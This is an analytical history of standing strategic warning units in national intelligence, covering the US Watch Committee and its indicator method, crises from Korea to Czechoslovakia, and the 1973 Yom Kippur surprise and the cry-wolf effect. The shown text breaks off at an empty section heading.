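# Standing strategic warning units in national intelligence

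## What a strategic warning unit does and how its influence can be judged

A strategic warning unit is a small standing staff in a government's intelligence services whose main task is to warn senior leaders of an emerging threat while they can still deter it or prepare for it. Its members work apart from the analysts who follow a particular country or subject. The United States created an early example, the Watch Committee, in 1950. Successor bodies continued the work until 2011, when the government abolished the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning, the senior official responsible for strategic warning across the intelligence agencies. Two other well-known units do a related job. The Red Cell of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which dates from September 2001, and the devil's advocate unit that Israeli military intelligence set up after the Yom Kippur War of 1973 both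 challenge the prevailing assessment so that leaders see a surprise coming in time.

The surprises that these units watch for are rare. A staff that exists only to anticipate them will spend most years reporting that nothing is coming, or that something might be, and then nothing comes. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Cynthia Grabo (2002) compared the routine report that finds no threat to insurance, since it assures readers that somebody has examined every possible sign. Grabo wrote for the Watch Committee throughout its existence and drafted the book in the early 1970s as a classified training manual. Her comparison is apt, but people sometimes drop insurance they have never claimed on, and readers may likewise lose interest in a unit that rarely finds a threat.

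### Terms

Strategic warning is notice to senior leaders of an emerging threat, early enough for a policy decision to deter it or prepare for it. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is imminent or under way. In *The Warning Renaissance*, Johnathan Proctor (2024), a former senior analyst in the Pentagon's Defense Warning Network, gives examples from the network's 2017 handbook. Growing political and economic tension between two states calls for strategic warning, months to years ahead, while troops crossing a border call for tactical warning, with hours or less to spare. The handbook also has a middle category, operational warning, for cases such as forces being positioned forward days or weeks before a campaign.

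The boundary between strategic and tactical warning has moved over time. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, found that early Cold War definitions limited tactical warning to attacks already launched, with missiles or bombers on their way. A 1979 directive from the Director of Central Intelligence excluded such warning from the intelligence function. Later definitions of tactical warning also covered warning before an attack. Grabo thought the line blurred in practice. She asked which kind of warning a message would have been if it had arrived in the early afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia. She also insisted that strategic warning is a judgment about whether an attack is probable, which analysts can sometimes make months ahead, and that it has no necessary connection with how soon the attack will come. Proctor would drop both terms because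 offices can use them to claim work or avoid it. That is a reasonable complaint about present practice, but a history of the units needs the terms because governments divided the work along that line.

An indicator is an observable event, such as the recall of reservists, that analysts expect to happen before an adversary carries out a threat. Grabo used "indicator" for the expected step and "indication" for evidence that it had happened. Warning staffs list their indicators in advance, as the Watch Committee did, and then look for them. A known weakness of this method is that a large military exercise held every autumn will produce most of the indicators of war each time.

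A miss is an event that happens without a warning, and an unconfirmed alarm is a warning that the event doesn't follow. An unconfirmed alarm may have been false, meaning that the event was not coming, but it may also have been premature, or it may have worked. People tend to call all three false alarms. Suppose a warning staff reports in March that a neighbouring state is preparing to invade. The government calls up reserves and sends an envoy, and by June the neighbour's troops have gone home. The troops may only have been on exercise, or their leaders may have postponed the attack, or given it up when they saw the reserves. The staff's own files will look the same in each case, and only the neighbour's records could show which explanation is right. Grabo wrote that nobody can confirm or refute a warning "until it is too late", and a warning that succeeds may never be confirmed.

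Leaders judge warnings before the archives open. If they mistake an unconfirmed alarm for a false one, they may respond less to the next, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Writers on warning disagree about how much damage this does. Proctor reports one view that leaders forgive a false alarm far more readily than a miss, and another that repeated false alarms dull the reactions of both analysts and leaders.

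### The path of a warning

A CIA study cited by Proctor describes the steps between the first sign of a threat and any response as a fragile chain. Collectors pick up signals, analysts work out what they mean, somebody communicates the result to a person with authority to act, and that person decides. John Gentry, a former CIA analyst, adds an earlier step, in which leaders and collectors settle what to look for. The warning fails if any one of these steps fails.

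In Grabo's account of the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950, there was a weakness at every stage of the warning process. American and allied forces under General Douglas MacArthur were advancing towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. They first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October, and the major Chinese offensive began on 26 November.

Collection went fairly well. The allies held Chinese prisoners and had identified units, and Chinese officials had told the Indian ambassador on 3 October that their forces would enter Korea if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel. But the allies underestimated total Chinese strength, a fault that lies somewhere between collection and analysis. The analysis was also slow. President Truman and MacArthur both came to their meeting on Wake Island on 15 October with the assessment that intervention was unlikely,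 and the interagency committee that judged enemy intentions did not give substantial warning of a major intervention until about 15 November. On communication, Grabo concedes that the committee's judgment could have been clearer and louder, and that nobody can now establish who read it or believed it. She had spent her career in warning, so her verdict on the committee may be generous. The failure at the decision stage is not in doubt, since no order halted the advance and no one prepared defences against a large Chinese attack.

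In other crises, warning failed more clearly at a single step. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, analysts of the Soviet Union and Berlin worked largely apart from analysts of Latin America almost until the missiles were discovered. They therefore failed to ask whether Moscow's apparent confidence of a Berlin settlement that year had anything to do with Cuba. In 1968 the agencies had abundant and reliable information about Czechoslovakia, but several important items apparently never reached senior intelligence officials. The volume of information was one reason, though Grabo suspected that errors of judgment mattered more.

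It is disputed how far a warning staff is responsible for whether policymakers act on its warnings. Proctor (2025) reviews *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a book whose editors, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, distinguish two kinds of failure. In Type A, the intelligence service fails to detect or communicate the threat. In Type B, policymakers receive the warning and do not act. Korea is hard to classify because it counts as Type B only if a muted committee judgment counts as communication. Henry Kissinger, a former US national security adviser, reputedly gave the policymaker's side of the argument when he said, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

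Grabo holds that a warning that leads to no action has failed, however good the analysis. Gentry and his co-author Joseph Gordon lean the same way. Their definition of strategic warning, as quoted by John Gilmour, includes recommending that leaders consider a decision or action. Serving officers apply a less demanding standard. Proctor consulted eleven of them in 2023 and drew on a workshop of about 25 people, and the prevailing opinion was that a warning should prompt a decision, which may be a decision to do nothing. The sample is small and comes from people with a professional interest in staying out of policy, but their standard allows for a leader who listens carefully and has good reasons to wait. Both views require receptivity, the willingness of a decision-maker to hear a warning and act on it.

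### Pearl Harbor and the case for a dedicated watch

The Japanese attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 made governments want somebody on permanent watch. Grabo points out that Japan's military growth and Pacific ambitions were almost as well recognised as Hitler's in Europe. Yet virtually no one, and none of the people who mattered, expected the attack.

Most later writers start from the explanation in Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished signals, the pieces of information that point to what the enemy is about to do, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading material that surrounds them. The Americans had signals but could not pick them out beforehand from everything else that was arriving, although anyone can do so in hindsight. Michael Handel, a scholar of surprise attack whom Proctor cites, argued that because an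 enemy may be practising deception, analysts have to treat true and false reports alike, and in that sense everything is noise until the event. If he is right, more collection will not solve the problem, since it brings in more reports of both kinds.

The Watch Committee was founded because of the memory of the attack, fear of the Soviet Union and the arrival of long-range weapons. Wohlstetter's book appeared twelve years after the committee began work, but her distinction fits the argument that Grabo later made for separate warning staffs. A fragment that looks worthless when it arrives may become a signal months later, provided someone has kept it and has time to go back to it. The analyst who writes the daily report has neither the time nor the incentive to do this. In a crisis, incoming material may grow tenfold, along with demands for briefings. Signs of attack may also thin out in the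 last ten days or two weeks before it begins, so a daily report may suggest that the danger is receding. Secrecy can also keep important news out of the daily report. In the week before President Kennedy announced the discovery of missiles in Cuba, the agencies could not mention it in their usual publications.

Grabo's further reason was that, in her experience, the best judgments in a crisis often came from a minority inside every agency, while the majority in all of them was wrong. Her observation carries some weight because she watched the process for three decades, but it is hard to test without a count of the minorities who raised false alarms. A dedicated staff also has to work from the same noisy information as everyone else.

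A separate staff is only one way of arranging the work. Gentry and Gordon, in *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), list six that states have used:

1. National leaders act as their own warning analysts.
2. Every analyst is a warning analyst: ordinary offices do the warning and no separate unit exists.
3. A separate organisation is responsible for warning.
4. A hybrid system combines a dedicated warning staff with warning duties for ordinary analysts.
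5. A whole-of-government system draws in departments outside intelligence.
6. There is no warning organisation, because the state has no effective intelligence system.

Gentry and Gordon appear to favour the hybrid. They firmly oppose relying on every analyst to warn, which they think the United States has done since it abolished the warning officer's post. Proctor sees a bystander effect under either arrangement. Other analysts may leave warning to a dedicated team if there is one, and if everyone shares the duty, each may assume that a colleague will do it.

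### The dilemma of timing

No form of organisation removes what Proctor considers the central difficulty of warning. Leaders have the most options when a threat is distant, but the evidence is then ambiguous and seldom moves them. By the time it is strong enough to persuade them, many of those options are gone. Suppose that a year before a possible invasion the signs are a hostile speech and a new railway siding near the border. A government could still buy equipment, find allies or negotiate, but these are demanding steps and both signs have innocent explanations. A week before the invasion, when field hospitals are going up behind the front, no one needs persuading, but the government can do little except put its troops on alert.

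Waiting for certainty risks delaying a warning until it is no longer useful. John Bird, a former National Intelligence Officer for Warning, said in a 2017 interview that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." Proctor contrasts this with the danger of warning too soon and crying wolf.

Some evidence suggests that late, precise warnings are the ones that get results. Erik Dahl, a scholar of surprise attack, argues that detailed tactical warning delivered to receptive leaders is what prevents attacks, even though leaders habitually ask for more strategic warning. Proctor reviewed the sixteen cases in Grønning and Stenslie's book and found that none contradicted Dahl and that they generally supported him. The cases are short and rest on public information, which often cannot establish what an intelligence service knew or when it knew it. Strategic warning also mattered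 in one case. General warnings about hostile business acquisitions led to a legal framework that allowed the authorities to act on specific, tactical warnings when a Russia-connected buyer tried to acquire the Norwegian company Bergen AS.

A strategic warning unit is assigned to work at the ambiguous end of this scale. A cool reception and a long run of unconfirmed warnings are therefore partly due to the job itself, and on their own are weak evidence about the quality of the unit's analysis.

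### Four measures of influence

For the same reason, counting correct predictions is a poor way to judge a unit's standing. Four other signs are better documented, and an observer can check them without knowing what an adversary intended.

Access to leaders is one sign of a unit's influence. Grabo held that a warning does not exist until it has reached the policymaker and he knows that he has been warned, so a sentence deep in a long report does not qualify. Access can be judged by whom the head of the unit could see, how often, and through how many intermediaries. An intermediary can sometimes help because, as Proctor observes, leaders may take bad news better from an adviser they already trust.

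A unit that can issue a warning without coordination, even over objections, also has a kind of power that its place on an organisation chart may not reveal. In coordination, all the offices concerned clear an intelligence text before it goes out. This catches mistakes, but it also gives every office that holds the majority view a chance to soften the text. Grabo had seen warnings pick up so many qualifications during coordination that the analyst's meaning disappeared. The usual remedy, a footnote recording one agency's dissent, does not help dissenters who are a minority in every agency.

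Staff and budget are the easiest measures of a unit's influence to count, and they show what a government will pay for in quiet years. They can mislead, because a small staff may have more influence with the president than a large one that spends its days on routine reports.

The remaining measure, whether recipients acted, is the closest to the purpose of warning but the hardest to interpret. Leaders sometimes act on their own reading of events before the formal warning arrives, in which case the unit deserves little of the credit. If their action prevents an attack, the warning is never confirmed, which may count against the unit later. Inaction is also ambiguous unless there is evidence that leaders considered the warning before setting it aside. In the Korean case, Grabo found no sign that the November judgment had changed any orders.

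## 1950–1975: the Watch Committee and its indicator lists

The interagency committee that gave its late judgment on Chinese intervention in November 1950 was three months old. American and British analysts had already been looking for signs of a Soviet attack for two years before that, with very little organisation. *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a chapter of *The Next War*, a history largely about Canadian intelligence, traces the effort to the communist coup in Prague in February 1948. British analysts then drew up a check list of signs that the Soviet army was about to move in Germany. American officials expanded it to 112 indicators and sent it back to London, where the Joint Intelligence Committee cut it to 81. When the State Department proposed a standing committee to judge the signs jointly, the CIA resisted because it regarded the task as its own. The agencies settled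 for naming "check list officers" who would meet informally.

*A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972) describes two groups that were compiling indications by early 1949, one interagency and the other inside Army intelligence. By the spring of 1950, both were gravely worried that the communist states were preparing aggression somewhere. Their reports had a small circulation and probably never reached policymakers. The agencies were still negotiating a charter for a proper committee when North Korea invaded the South on 25 June.

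On this account the fault lay in communication, but Euan Davis describes a different problem in *A Watchman for All Seasons*. He recalls that the agencies had warned repeatedly over the previous year about North Korean intentions and capabilities, and that every earlier burst of activity north of the border had turned out to be preparation for manoeuvres. He thought the repeated warnings had dulled the reactions of both analysts and policymakers. If he was right, the cry-wolf effect predated the first US warning unit.

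The invasion of South Korea ended the argument over whether to have a committee. Within weeks Air Force and Navy officers were attending a weekly meeting under an Army chairman, and the State Department, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Federal Bureau of Investigation soon joined them. On 7 December 1950, as Chinese forces drove the allies back, the agency heads agreed to make this group the government's single Watch Committee. The Department of the Army's *Watch Committee Terms of Reference* (1950) gave it the mission to "collect, evaluate, analyze, and report indications of Soviet-Communist intentions of hostile action." The committee met in the Pentagon on Wednesdays at ten. Members were to report urgent conclusions to their agency heads orally, and the written report was to include any opposing views that the members could not quickly resolve.

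### The National Indications Center

Committee members had other jobs and worked on warning only when called. Some of the pressure for a full-time staff came from the Air Defense Command, which would have to fight off a bomber attack. The members visited the command in Colorado in August 1953, and it followed up with a memorandum, *Need for a World-wide Indications System* (1953), on how heavily air defense depended on adequate warning. A study group under Huntington Sheldon of the CIA also went to Colorado and recommended a central indications center on the same model. The National Indications Center opened in 1954, and a senior CIA official took over as chair of the Watch Committee.

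The National Security Council also settled a dispute about the committee's access to information. CIA officials had complained that a staff that saw only enemy activity would misread it, because a Soviet alert might be a response to an American one. The council therefore agreed to give the committee all significant intelligence, however sensitive, and news of important American military and diplomatic moves.

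Official expectations of the system were nevertheless modest. A 1954 national estimate predicted 30 days' to six months' notice of a full-scale Soviet attack if the Soviet Union mobilised first. It added that by 1957 there might be only a few hours' warning, or none beyond what radar could give.

*The Monitoring of War Indicators*, by Thomas Patton in the CIA's journal, is the fullest description of the center at work. It describes a staff of 25, made up of officers of colonel or naval captain rank from the main intelligence agencies, with clerical and technical help. A duty officer was there around the clock. The Deputy Director of Central Intelligence chaired the committee, whose members were generals or senior colonels. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, joined the committee in 1958. In 1961 the new Defense Intelligence Agency replaced the armed services,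 which stayed on as observers.

The committee's week began on Friday with the screening of incoming reports. On Monday afternoon the center sent the agencies a draft agenda, and on Tuesday each agency held a "pre-watch" meeting to choose its material. On Wednesday morning the committee reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and wrote its conclusions in the same meeting. Members then checked the wording with their agency heads, and on Thursday desk analysts in every major agency commented on the supporting text. The printed Watch Report went out on Friday morning to government officials in Washington and other recipients around the world. The committee also exchanged reports with its counterparts in Commonwealth countries.

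Patton admitted that the procedure was ponderous, but he thought the weekly practice made the agencies quick in an emergency. On occasion the White House had a conclusion less than an hour after the committee was summoned, which is good evidence of the committee's access. The committee was much weaker on independence, since it could issue nothing without coordination. Patton saw this as a strength, because joint deliberation would keep a body of specialists from raising too many false alarms.

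### The indicator method

To draw up an indicator list, analysts put themselves in the place of an enemy staff that has decided on war, or may soon do so, and work out what it would have to do first. Patton asked them to assume, without claiming it was true, that the Soviet Union was looking for an opportune moment to attack, that it would try for maximum surprise, perhaps in a period of calm, and that it might go ahead with weaker forces than Americans would think necessary. He wanted analysts to keep these assumptions in mind while reading each report, so that they would consider whether a military exercise might be a deployment before dismissing it.

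The analysts then listed the steps an outsider could observe and sorted them by how much commitment each implied. Patton's lists had four stages. Long-range indicators concerned the build-up of particular military capabilities, which a state might pursue without planning a war. Medium-range indicators might follow a decision to prepare the country for any eventuality. Short-range indicators covered the alerting and positioning of forces for a specific operation, and immediate indicators covered the last acts before an attack. Costly and urgent steps belonged towards the end of the list because a government seldom takes them without a strong reason.

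Collectors had separate lists of what to look for. One covered changes in Soviet broadcasting. Another would cover things that American embassy staff in Moscow could notice on an ordinary day, such as closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, either of which might indicate civil defence preparations. A list for rail travellers would cover things visible from a train window. Other lists named military units whose activity would matter, including an air transport unit suspected of existing only to carry nuclear weapons to operational commands.

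The staff compared incoming reports with the lists. They kept card files by subject, date and apparent direction of attack, and entered developments on long rolls of chart paper. When a report matched a major indicator, they asked collectors in the field about other indicators that should accompany it. State Department officials had feared from the beginning that the lists would make watching mechanical. Patton shared the concern, and he was wary of proposals to feed weighted reports into a machine that would give a "temperature" reading, because both the reports and the weights were uncertain.

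The last step was to draw a conclusion, and Patton wanted warnings to be given in stages. The first might express only unease. The second would be that hostilities could be close if certain further things happened, and the last would express a conviction that an attack was coming.

### A worked example

Davis illustrated the warning analyst's task with Great Frusina, a fictional country invented by Sherman Kent, who had directed the CIA's Office of National Estimates. Great Frusina threatens a small neighbour, Outer Riding, over its treatment of a Frusinian minority. The United States has a defence pact with Outer Riding. A political analyst sees a government trying to distract its own discontented citizens. An economic analyst calculates how long it would take to supply an intervention, and a military analyst counts the units exercising near the border. The warning analyst asks whether the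 quarrel could be cover for a surprise attack on the United States itself.

Suppose that the following reports then arrive. They are invented, but most of the indicators behind them appear in Davis, Patton or Grabo.

| Stage | Report | Meaning if an attack is coming | Innocent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long range | Heavy bombers fly farther from home than last year | Rehearsal | Ordinary growth in training |
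| Medium range | Reservists receive new cards | Partial mobilisation | A change in paperwork |
| Short range | More submarines than usual leave their normal area | Forces taking up position | A naval exercise |
| Immediate | Museums in the capital crate their paintings | Preparation for retaliation | A civil defence drill |

All four stages now have a match, but the count alone proves little. Grabo's 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence* recommends Bayes' theorem as a way to make analysts weigh each report separately. Under the theorem, a report raises the estimated chance of attack only to the extent that the report is more likely if an attack is coming than if one is not. Suppose the staff starts with a 5 per cent chance of attack. Submarine movements of this kind would precede nine attacks in ten, but they would also accompany six harmless exercises in ten, so the report raises the estimate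 only to about 7 per cent. Crated paintings would precede half of all attacks but accompany only one exercise in twenty, so if the two reports are independent, the second raises the estimate to about 44 per cent.

That is alarming, but the calculation covers only attacks and exercises. Davis pointed out that an enemy may also be bluffing, or preparing to defend itself against an attack it wrongly expects. A bluffing government might also crate the paintings to make its bluff believable, and one that feared an American strike certainly would. If those explanations are as plausible as an attack, the report on the museums does little to show which is correct.

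Great Frusina could make matters worse through deception. It could announce an exercise and offer to negotiate, two simple ruses that Grabo said had worked repeatedly. It could also leak a date for the attack and let it pass. Genuine delays may do the same damage. Early in the Second World War, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack in the west, often at the last minute, and a German informant kept giving the Dutch military attaché dates that were correct at the time. By the time the final warning arrived, Dutch officials no longer believed it, and neither the Dutch nor the French alerted their forces for the attack on 10 May 1940.

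Another difficulty is that what counts as normal changes. Before 1967 the Soviet navy did not keep a squadron of surface ships in the Mediterranean year-round. A few years later its presence was routine, and a report that would once have counted as an indication no longer did. An enemy attacking with missiles alone might also make almost no visible preparations. Patton conceded that the center had not managed to write a satisfactory list for missiles.

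### Grabo's handbook and the warning analyst

Grabo wrote her handbook because most analysts had little experience with warning. She counted only about a dozen crises in twenty years that were worth studying for warning, and few analysts had worked on more than two or three. The handbook was meant to make up for this inexperience, with chapters on mobilisation, supply, political signs, deception and the wording of judgments. Grabo wrote it in her own time, without official sponsorship, and the Defense Intelligence Agency printed it in volumes between 1972 and 1974.

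Grabo wanted warning analysts kept free of current intelligence, the daily reporting of events, and also thought temperament mattered. She wrote in the 1987 monograph that some people are better than others at setting aside what they already believe. Rigorous academic training may even be a handicap, because it teaches people to wait for adequate evidence, while a warning analyst has to judge before that evidence exists.

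Patton had similarly described officers given the job as "enthusiasts, if not zealots". Davis was less inclined to treat them as a distinct type. He saw a warning analyst as a current intelligence analyst who was told to read the same material for threats and had no other duty. If Davis was right, a government could create warning analysts by changing job descriptions, and a permanent unit would need a further justification. He and Grabo also disagreed about whether the warning analyst should argue for the worst possible case. Davis expected this, though he wanted a realistic judgment at the end. Grabo called the idea that arguing the worst case was the analyst's function "totally erroneous", because a unit that always presented the worst interpretation would lose all credibility.

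Grabo had a large stake in these questions, since the handbook defends both the method and the staff that employed her. She wrote in its opening pages that analysts using indicators had correctly forecast the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention, and were not believed. Her history of the period supports a weaker claim about the North Korean attack, since she says that the two early groups expected aggression in one or more areas but not that they singled out Korea. In 1987 she wrote that the invasion had caught the intelligence agencies "largely by surprise". She also acknowledged the committee's faults. In 1972 she warned that the system's emphasis on unanimity could water down its judgments and suppress minority views, as its critics would soon argue.

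### Four crises

The Suez crisis of 1956 shows most clearly what the committee could do. On 24 October the intelligence chiefs agreed not to ask for any revision of their estimates for at least another week, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Two days later the center's director sent them a more worrying paper, *Possibility of Israeli Raid on Egypt* (Hitchcock, 1956). It reported that the committee's members generally agreed that major Israeli reprisals had become more likely, probably against Egypt. But they believed that Israel had not mobilised fully, and inferred that it did not intend a general war.

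That inference lasted two days, until the committee held an emergency session at noon on 28 October and issued a special report on a possible attack against Egypt. The supporting paper, *Evidence Bearing On The Possibility Of An Israeli Attack On Egypt* (Hitchcock, 1956), put Israeli mobilisation at 80 per cent of the maximum, with 170,000 people on active duty, and noted that the army was requisitioning civilian vehicles and construction equipment. Israel invaded on 29 October.

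President Eisenhower acted before the special report appeared. In *The Sinai-Suez Campaign*, Eisenhower (1956) told the public on 28 October that he had written to the Israeli prime minister the previous morning, urging him to take no forcible initiative. He sent the letter a day after the committee's first paper and a day before its special report, so the committee may have influenced him, but the dates don't prove that it did. That evening his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, questioned the Israeli ambassador, Abba Eban. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1956) records Eban's reply that the mobilisation was defensive and Dulles's remark that Israel had never been as safe as it was then. Eban repeated the assurance on the day of the attack. Leaders were receptive in this case and acted, but the committee's clearest alarm came only about a day before the attack,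 which is closer to tactical warning than to the strategic warning the committee existed to provide.

The evidence on Hungary, where a revolt began in the same month, is much thinner, and it is not enough to judge whether the Watch Committee gave warning or failed to. The CIA's weekly summary of 18 October, which The New York Sun's *Price of Freedom* quotes, reported the American legation's view that Soviet intervention had become less likely. Demonstrations broke out five days later. The summary was not a Watch Committee report, so it cannot show what the committee believed. Soviet officials then agreed to withdraw from Budapest and appeared willing to discuss leaving the country, while more of their troops arrived. Davis thought these concessions might have been a charade. Soviet forces crushed the revolt in early November, and the United States did not intervene. The CIA annexed a Watch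 Committee memorandum dated 9 November to its *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956), but the assault on Budapest had begun five days earlier.

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly deployed missiles to Cuba. Grabo judged that any political hints of its intention were ambiguous at best. Military activity was easier to see, and she counted the crisis among the four great warning problems of the period partly because obvious deployments had accompanied the secret ones. A reconnaissance aircraft settled the question in mid-October by photographing the missile sites. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. The government had time to choose a response, but there is no good evidence that the Watch Committee or its lists were the reason.

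In the case of Czechoslovakia, by contrast, Moscow made no secret of its anger at the reforms in Prague. Davis reports that several weeks before the invasion of 20 August 1968, the warning organization judged that Soviet forces were militarily ready to intervene if the Kremlin thought it necessary. He offered this as a satisfactory example of what strategic intelligence could provide. The judgment was accurate, but it did not address whether the Soviet Union was likely to invade, and Grabo held that strategic warning was a judgment of probability. Many analysts argued strongly that summer that fear of world opinion would hold Moscow back, but both they and their opponents could accept a statement about readiness.

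Western governments did not try to stop the invasion. Grabo maintained in 1987 that no amount of warning would have changed the military outcome, and she was probably right. The committee's best recorded success of the decade therefore gave leaders little they could use.

### The closure of 1975

By then, complaints about the center were several years old. After the building of the Berlin Wall and a coup in Syria, both in 1961, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board examined what the agencies had known in advance. *The Watch Committee* (1962), an Army briefing paper in the CIA's files, summarises an accompanying memorandum by J. Patrick Coyne. Coyne wrote that the center had always been understaffed, that agencies sent it some information late or not at all, and that it worked more like a secretariat than a warning center. He wanted the agencies to explore abolishing it and giving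 its work to a Defense Intelligence Agency center. He also asked that Watch Reports reflect significant differences of view, which the terms of reference had required since 1950.

The agencies reviewed their own work and found the center properly organised and effective. They asked for about six more people and proposed renaming it the National Warning Center. They conceded that it was not receiving certain closely held messages, although the National Security Council had promised it everything significant eight years earlier.

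In the 1972 handbook, Grabo wrote that the interagency effort was "probably here to stay". A new round of criticism began late that year. CIA's memorandum *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (6 March 1975) gives the sequence. A critical study in 1972 eventually led to a 1974 CIA report, which was also critical. Officers who had taken part in the committee's work wanted to keep a watch body but revive it, narrow its priorities to the most direct threats, move its staff closer to analysts and communications, and place it under an oversight group. The agencies agreed on a replacement on 18 February 1975, and a smaller Strategic Warning Staff took over on 3 March. Some accounts date the committee's closure to 1974, which may be because of the report that led to it.

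According to the memorandum, the committee and its staff had drawn criticism for years and "had never really changed" how they worked. The most specific complaint was about the "least common denominator approach", in which a report contained only what every agency would accept. The new staff would therefore take contributions from the agencies but keep the right to publish its own interpretation. The surprise attack on Israel in October 1973 fell between the two critical studies and may have added urgency, though the memorandum does not list it as a reason. Grabo later wrote only that her committee ended "for a variety of reasons".

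The routine reports were dull. Grabo conceded that they might contain little from week to week, and their standard conclusion was that the Soviet Union would not start hostilities "in the near future", a phrase that could cover anything from a week to several months. Years of such findings may have driven readers away, but senior officials also had current intelligence publications and briefings, which were their main source even in a crisis. The new staff planned to report monthly instead of weekly, perhaps because its designers thought a weekly finding of no attack was not worth the labour.

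All of this evidence is circumstantial. Neither the 1975 memorandum nor Grabo's account mentions a loss of readers, and no circulation figures or complaints from White House officials point to one. The documented criticism is that the agencies watered down the reports to reach agreement, which would have weakened an alarm as much as a reassurance. The planners also intended to send the new monthly report to everyone who had received the old one, which suggests they thought the old report still had readers.

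## 1973–1984: the Yom Kippur War and the theory of false alarms

On 6 October 1973, between the two critical studies of the Watch Committee, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together on Yom Kippur, the holiest day in the Jewish calendar. Most of Israel's army was at home. Five months earlier, the country had been on alert for an Egyptian attack that did not come. Writers on warning often cite this sequence because it looks like a damaging example of the cry-wolf effect. The October attack also prompted three well-known papers on whether any reform of intelligence can prevent surprise.

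### An alert in spring and a surprise in October

Israel had occupied the Sinai peninsula and the Golan Heights since the Six-Day War of 1967. It kept a small standing army and relied on reservists, who needed about two days to reach the front in strength, so its defence depended on warning. Military intelligence (AMAN) supplied the national estimate. Its officers assumed that Syria would not fight without Egypt, and that Egypt would not start a war until it could challenge Israeli control of the air, which they did not expect before 1975.

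In April 1973 reports of Egyptian preparations cast doubt on that assumption. Major General Eli Zeira, the director of AMAN, still thought war unlikely. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, took the danger more seriously, and the army began an alert that lasted into August. The army called up some reservists, moved stores closer to the fronts and sped up the formation of new units. The cost is usually given as about $10 million, although estimates vary depending on what they include.

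No attack came, and Zeira appeared to have been right. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, later wrote that he had never meant to attack in May and had staged preparations to mislead Israel. Other accounts say that he planned a spring war and postponed it, which would make the alarm premature rather than false. In the summer of 1973, Israeli leaders could not tell whether Egypt had dropped a real plan to attack or never had one.

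The signs were stronger in the autumn. Syria had about 250 tanks near the front in the spring and 850 by early October, and its anti-aircraft missile batteries there had increased from 2 in May to 31. *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War* (Ben-Zvi, 1995) reconstructs the Israeli reaction, drawing on the report of the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry. Major General Yitzhak Hoffi, who commanded the northern front, described the build-up to the general staff on 24 September. Dayan visited the Golan two days later. The missiles disturbed him most, because Syria had placed them where they could protect an advancing army, rather than around Damascus. The Israeli army improved its ditches and minefields and increased its tanks on the Golan from 70 to 188 by 5 October.

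Israeli leaders took longer to change their minds about Egypt. The Egyptian press had announced an exercise along the Suez Canal that would end on 7 October, and Zeira thought the exercise explained the troop movements. AMAN noticed on 29 September that the Egyptians were practising with whole divisions and stockpiling more ammunition than in any earlier exercise. Two days later observation posts reported that Egyptian engineers were clearing minefields and bringing bridging equipment to the canal. Dayan still expected any war to stay in the north. He changed his mind on the evening of 4 October, when he learned that Soviet aircraft had arrived to evacuate the families of Soviet advisers.

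The decisive warning came from an agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. According to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, the government learned early on 6 October that war would begin late that afternoon. Elazar asked for full mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike on Syria. Dayan wanted a smaller call-up. He and the prime minister, Golda Meir, rejected the strike because they did not want the world to blame Israel for the war. Meir authorised a large mobilisation less than five hours before the fighting began. The attack came at two in the afternoon, four hours earlier than the Israelis expected. Israel had the advantage by the ceasefire, but it had lost more than 2,500 soldiers.

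### What the first alert did to the second

The most direct evidence that the spring alert did damage is in a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Betts. It reports that Israeli commanders put the probability of attack higher in May than in October. Elazar had been wrong in May, and he complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Betts got this second-hand from a fellow scholar, but another incident also suggests that the alert did damage. Shortly before the war, Aryeh Shalev, AMAN's head of research, told Meir that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise. He reminded her that AMAN had been right in May, and again judged the risk of war to be low.

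Both incidents concern who had credibility in an argument and are weak evidence that Israeli leaders had grown tired of alarms in general. Dayan took the danger seriously in the spring and was alarmed again in late September, within days of Hoffi's report. Zeira had not believed in the danger in the spring, so disappointment cannot explain his disbelief in the autumn. The spring alert seems to have reduced Elazar's influence and increased that of the officers who would misjudge the danger in the autumn.

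Other explanations of the surprise don't depend on an earlier alarm. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) argues that both the American and the Israeli governments thought an attack illogical because Israel was so much stronger. *The Yom Kippur War* (Segal, Ahn and Jalota, 2012) blames misperception, arguing that leaders in both countries had ruled out total war and dismissed signs of a limited one as noise because it did not fit their expectations. The United States had not paid for the spring alert and was surprised anyway, but this is only weak evidence against the cry-wolf explanation because American analysts had relied heavily on AMAN's estimate.

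Ben-Zvi disputes a premise these accounts share. He thinks most Israeli leaders had stopped misjudging Arab intentions before the war began, but failed to prepare because they underrated Arab capabilities. They believed the standing army and air force could hold both fronts while the reserves mobilised. They underestimated how much new Soviet missiles would keep Israeli aircraft from supporting ground troops.

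This is persuasive for the Golan, where Dayan acted on his fears, but less so for the canal. Ben-Zvi writes that the leaders were convinced by the morning of 5 October, partly because he dates the Mossad's warning to that day. If the warning arrived on 6 October, the date given in The Cairo Review, they had been certain for only a few hours when the war began. The unconfirmed alarm of May was therefore probably one cause of the slow response, but Israel might well have been surprised even without it.

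### Can reorganisation prevent surprise?

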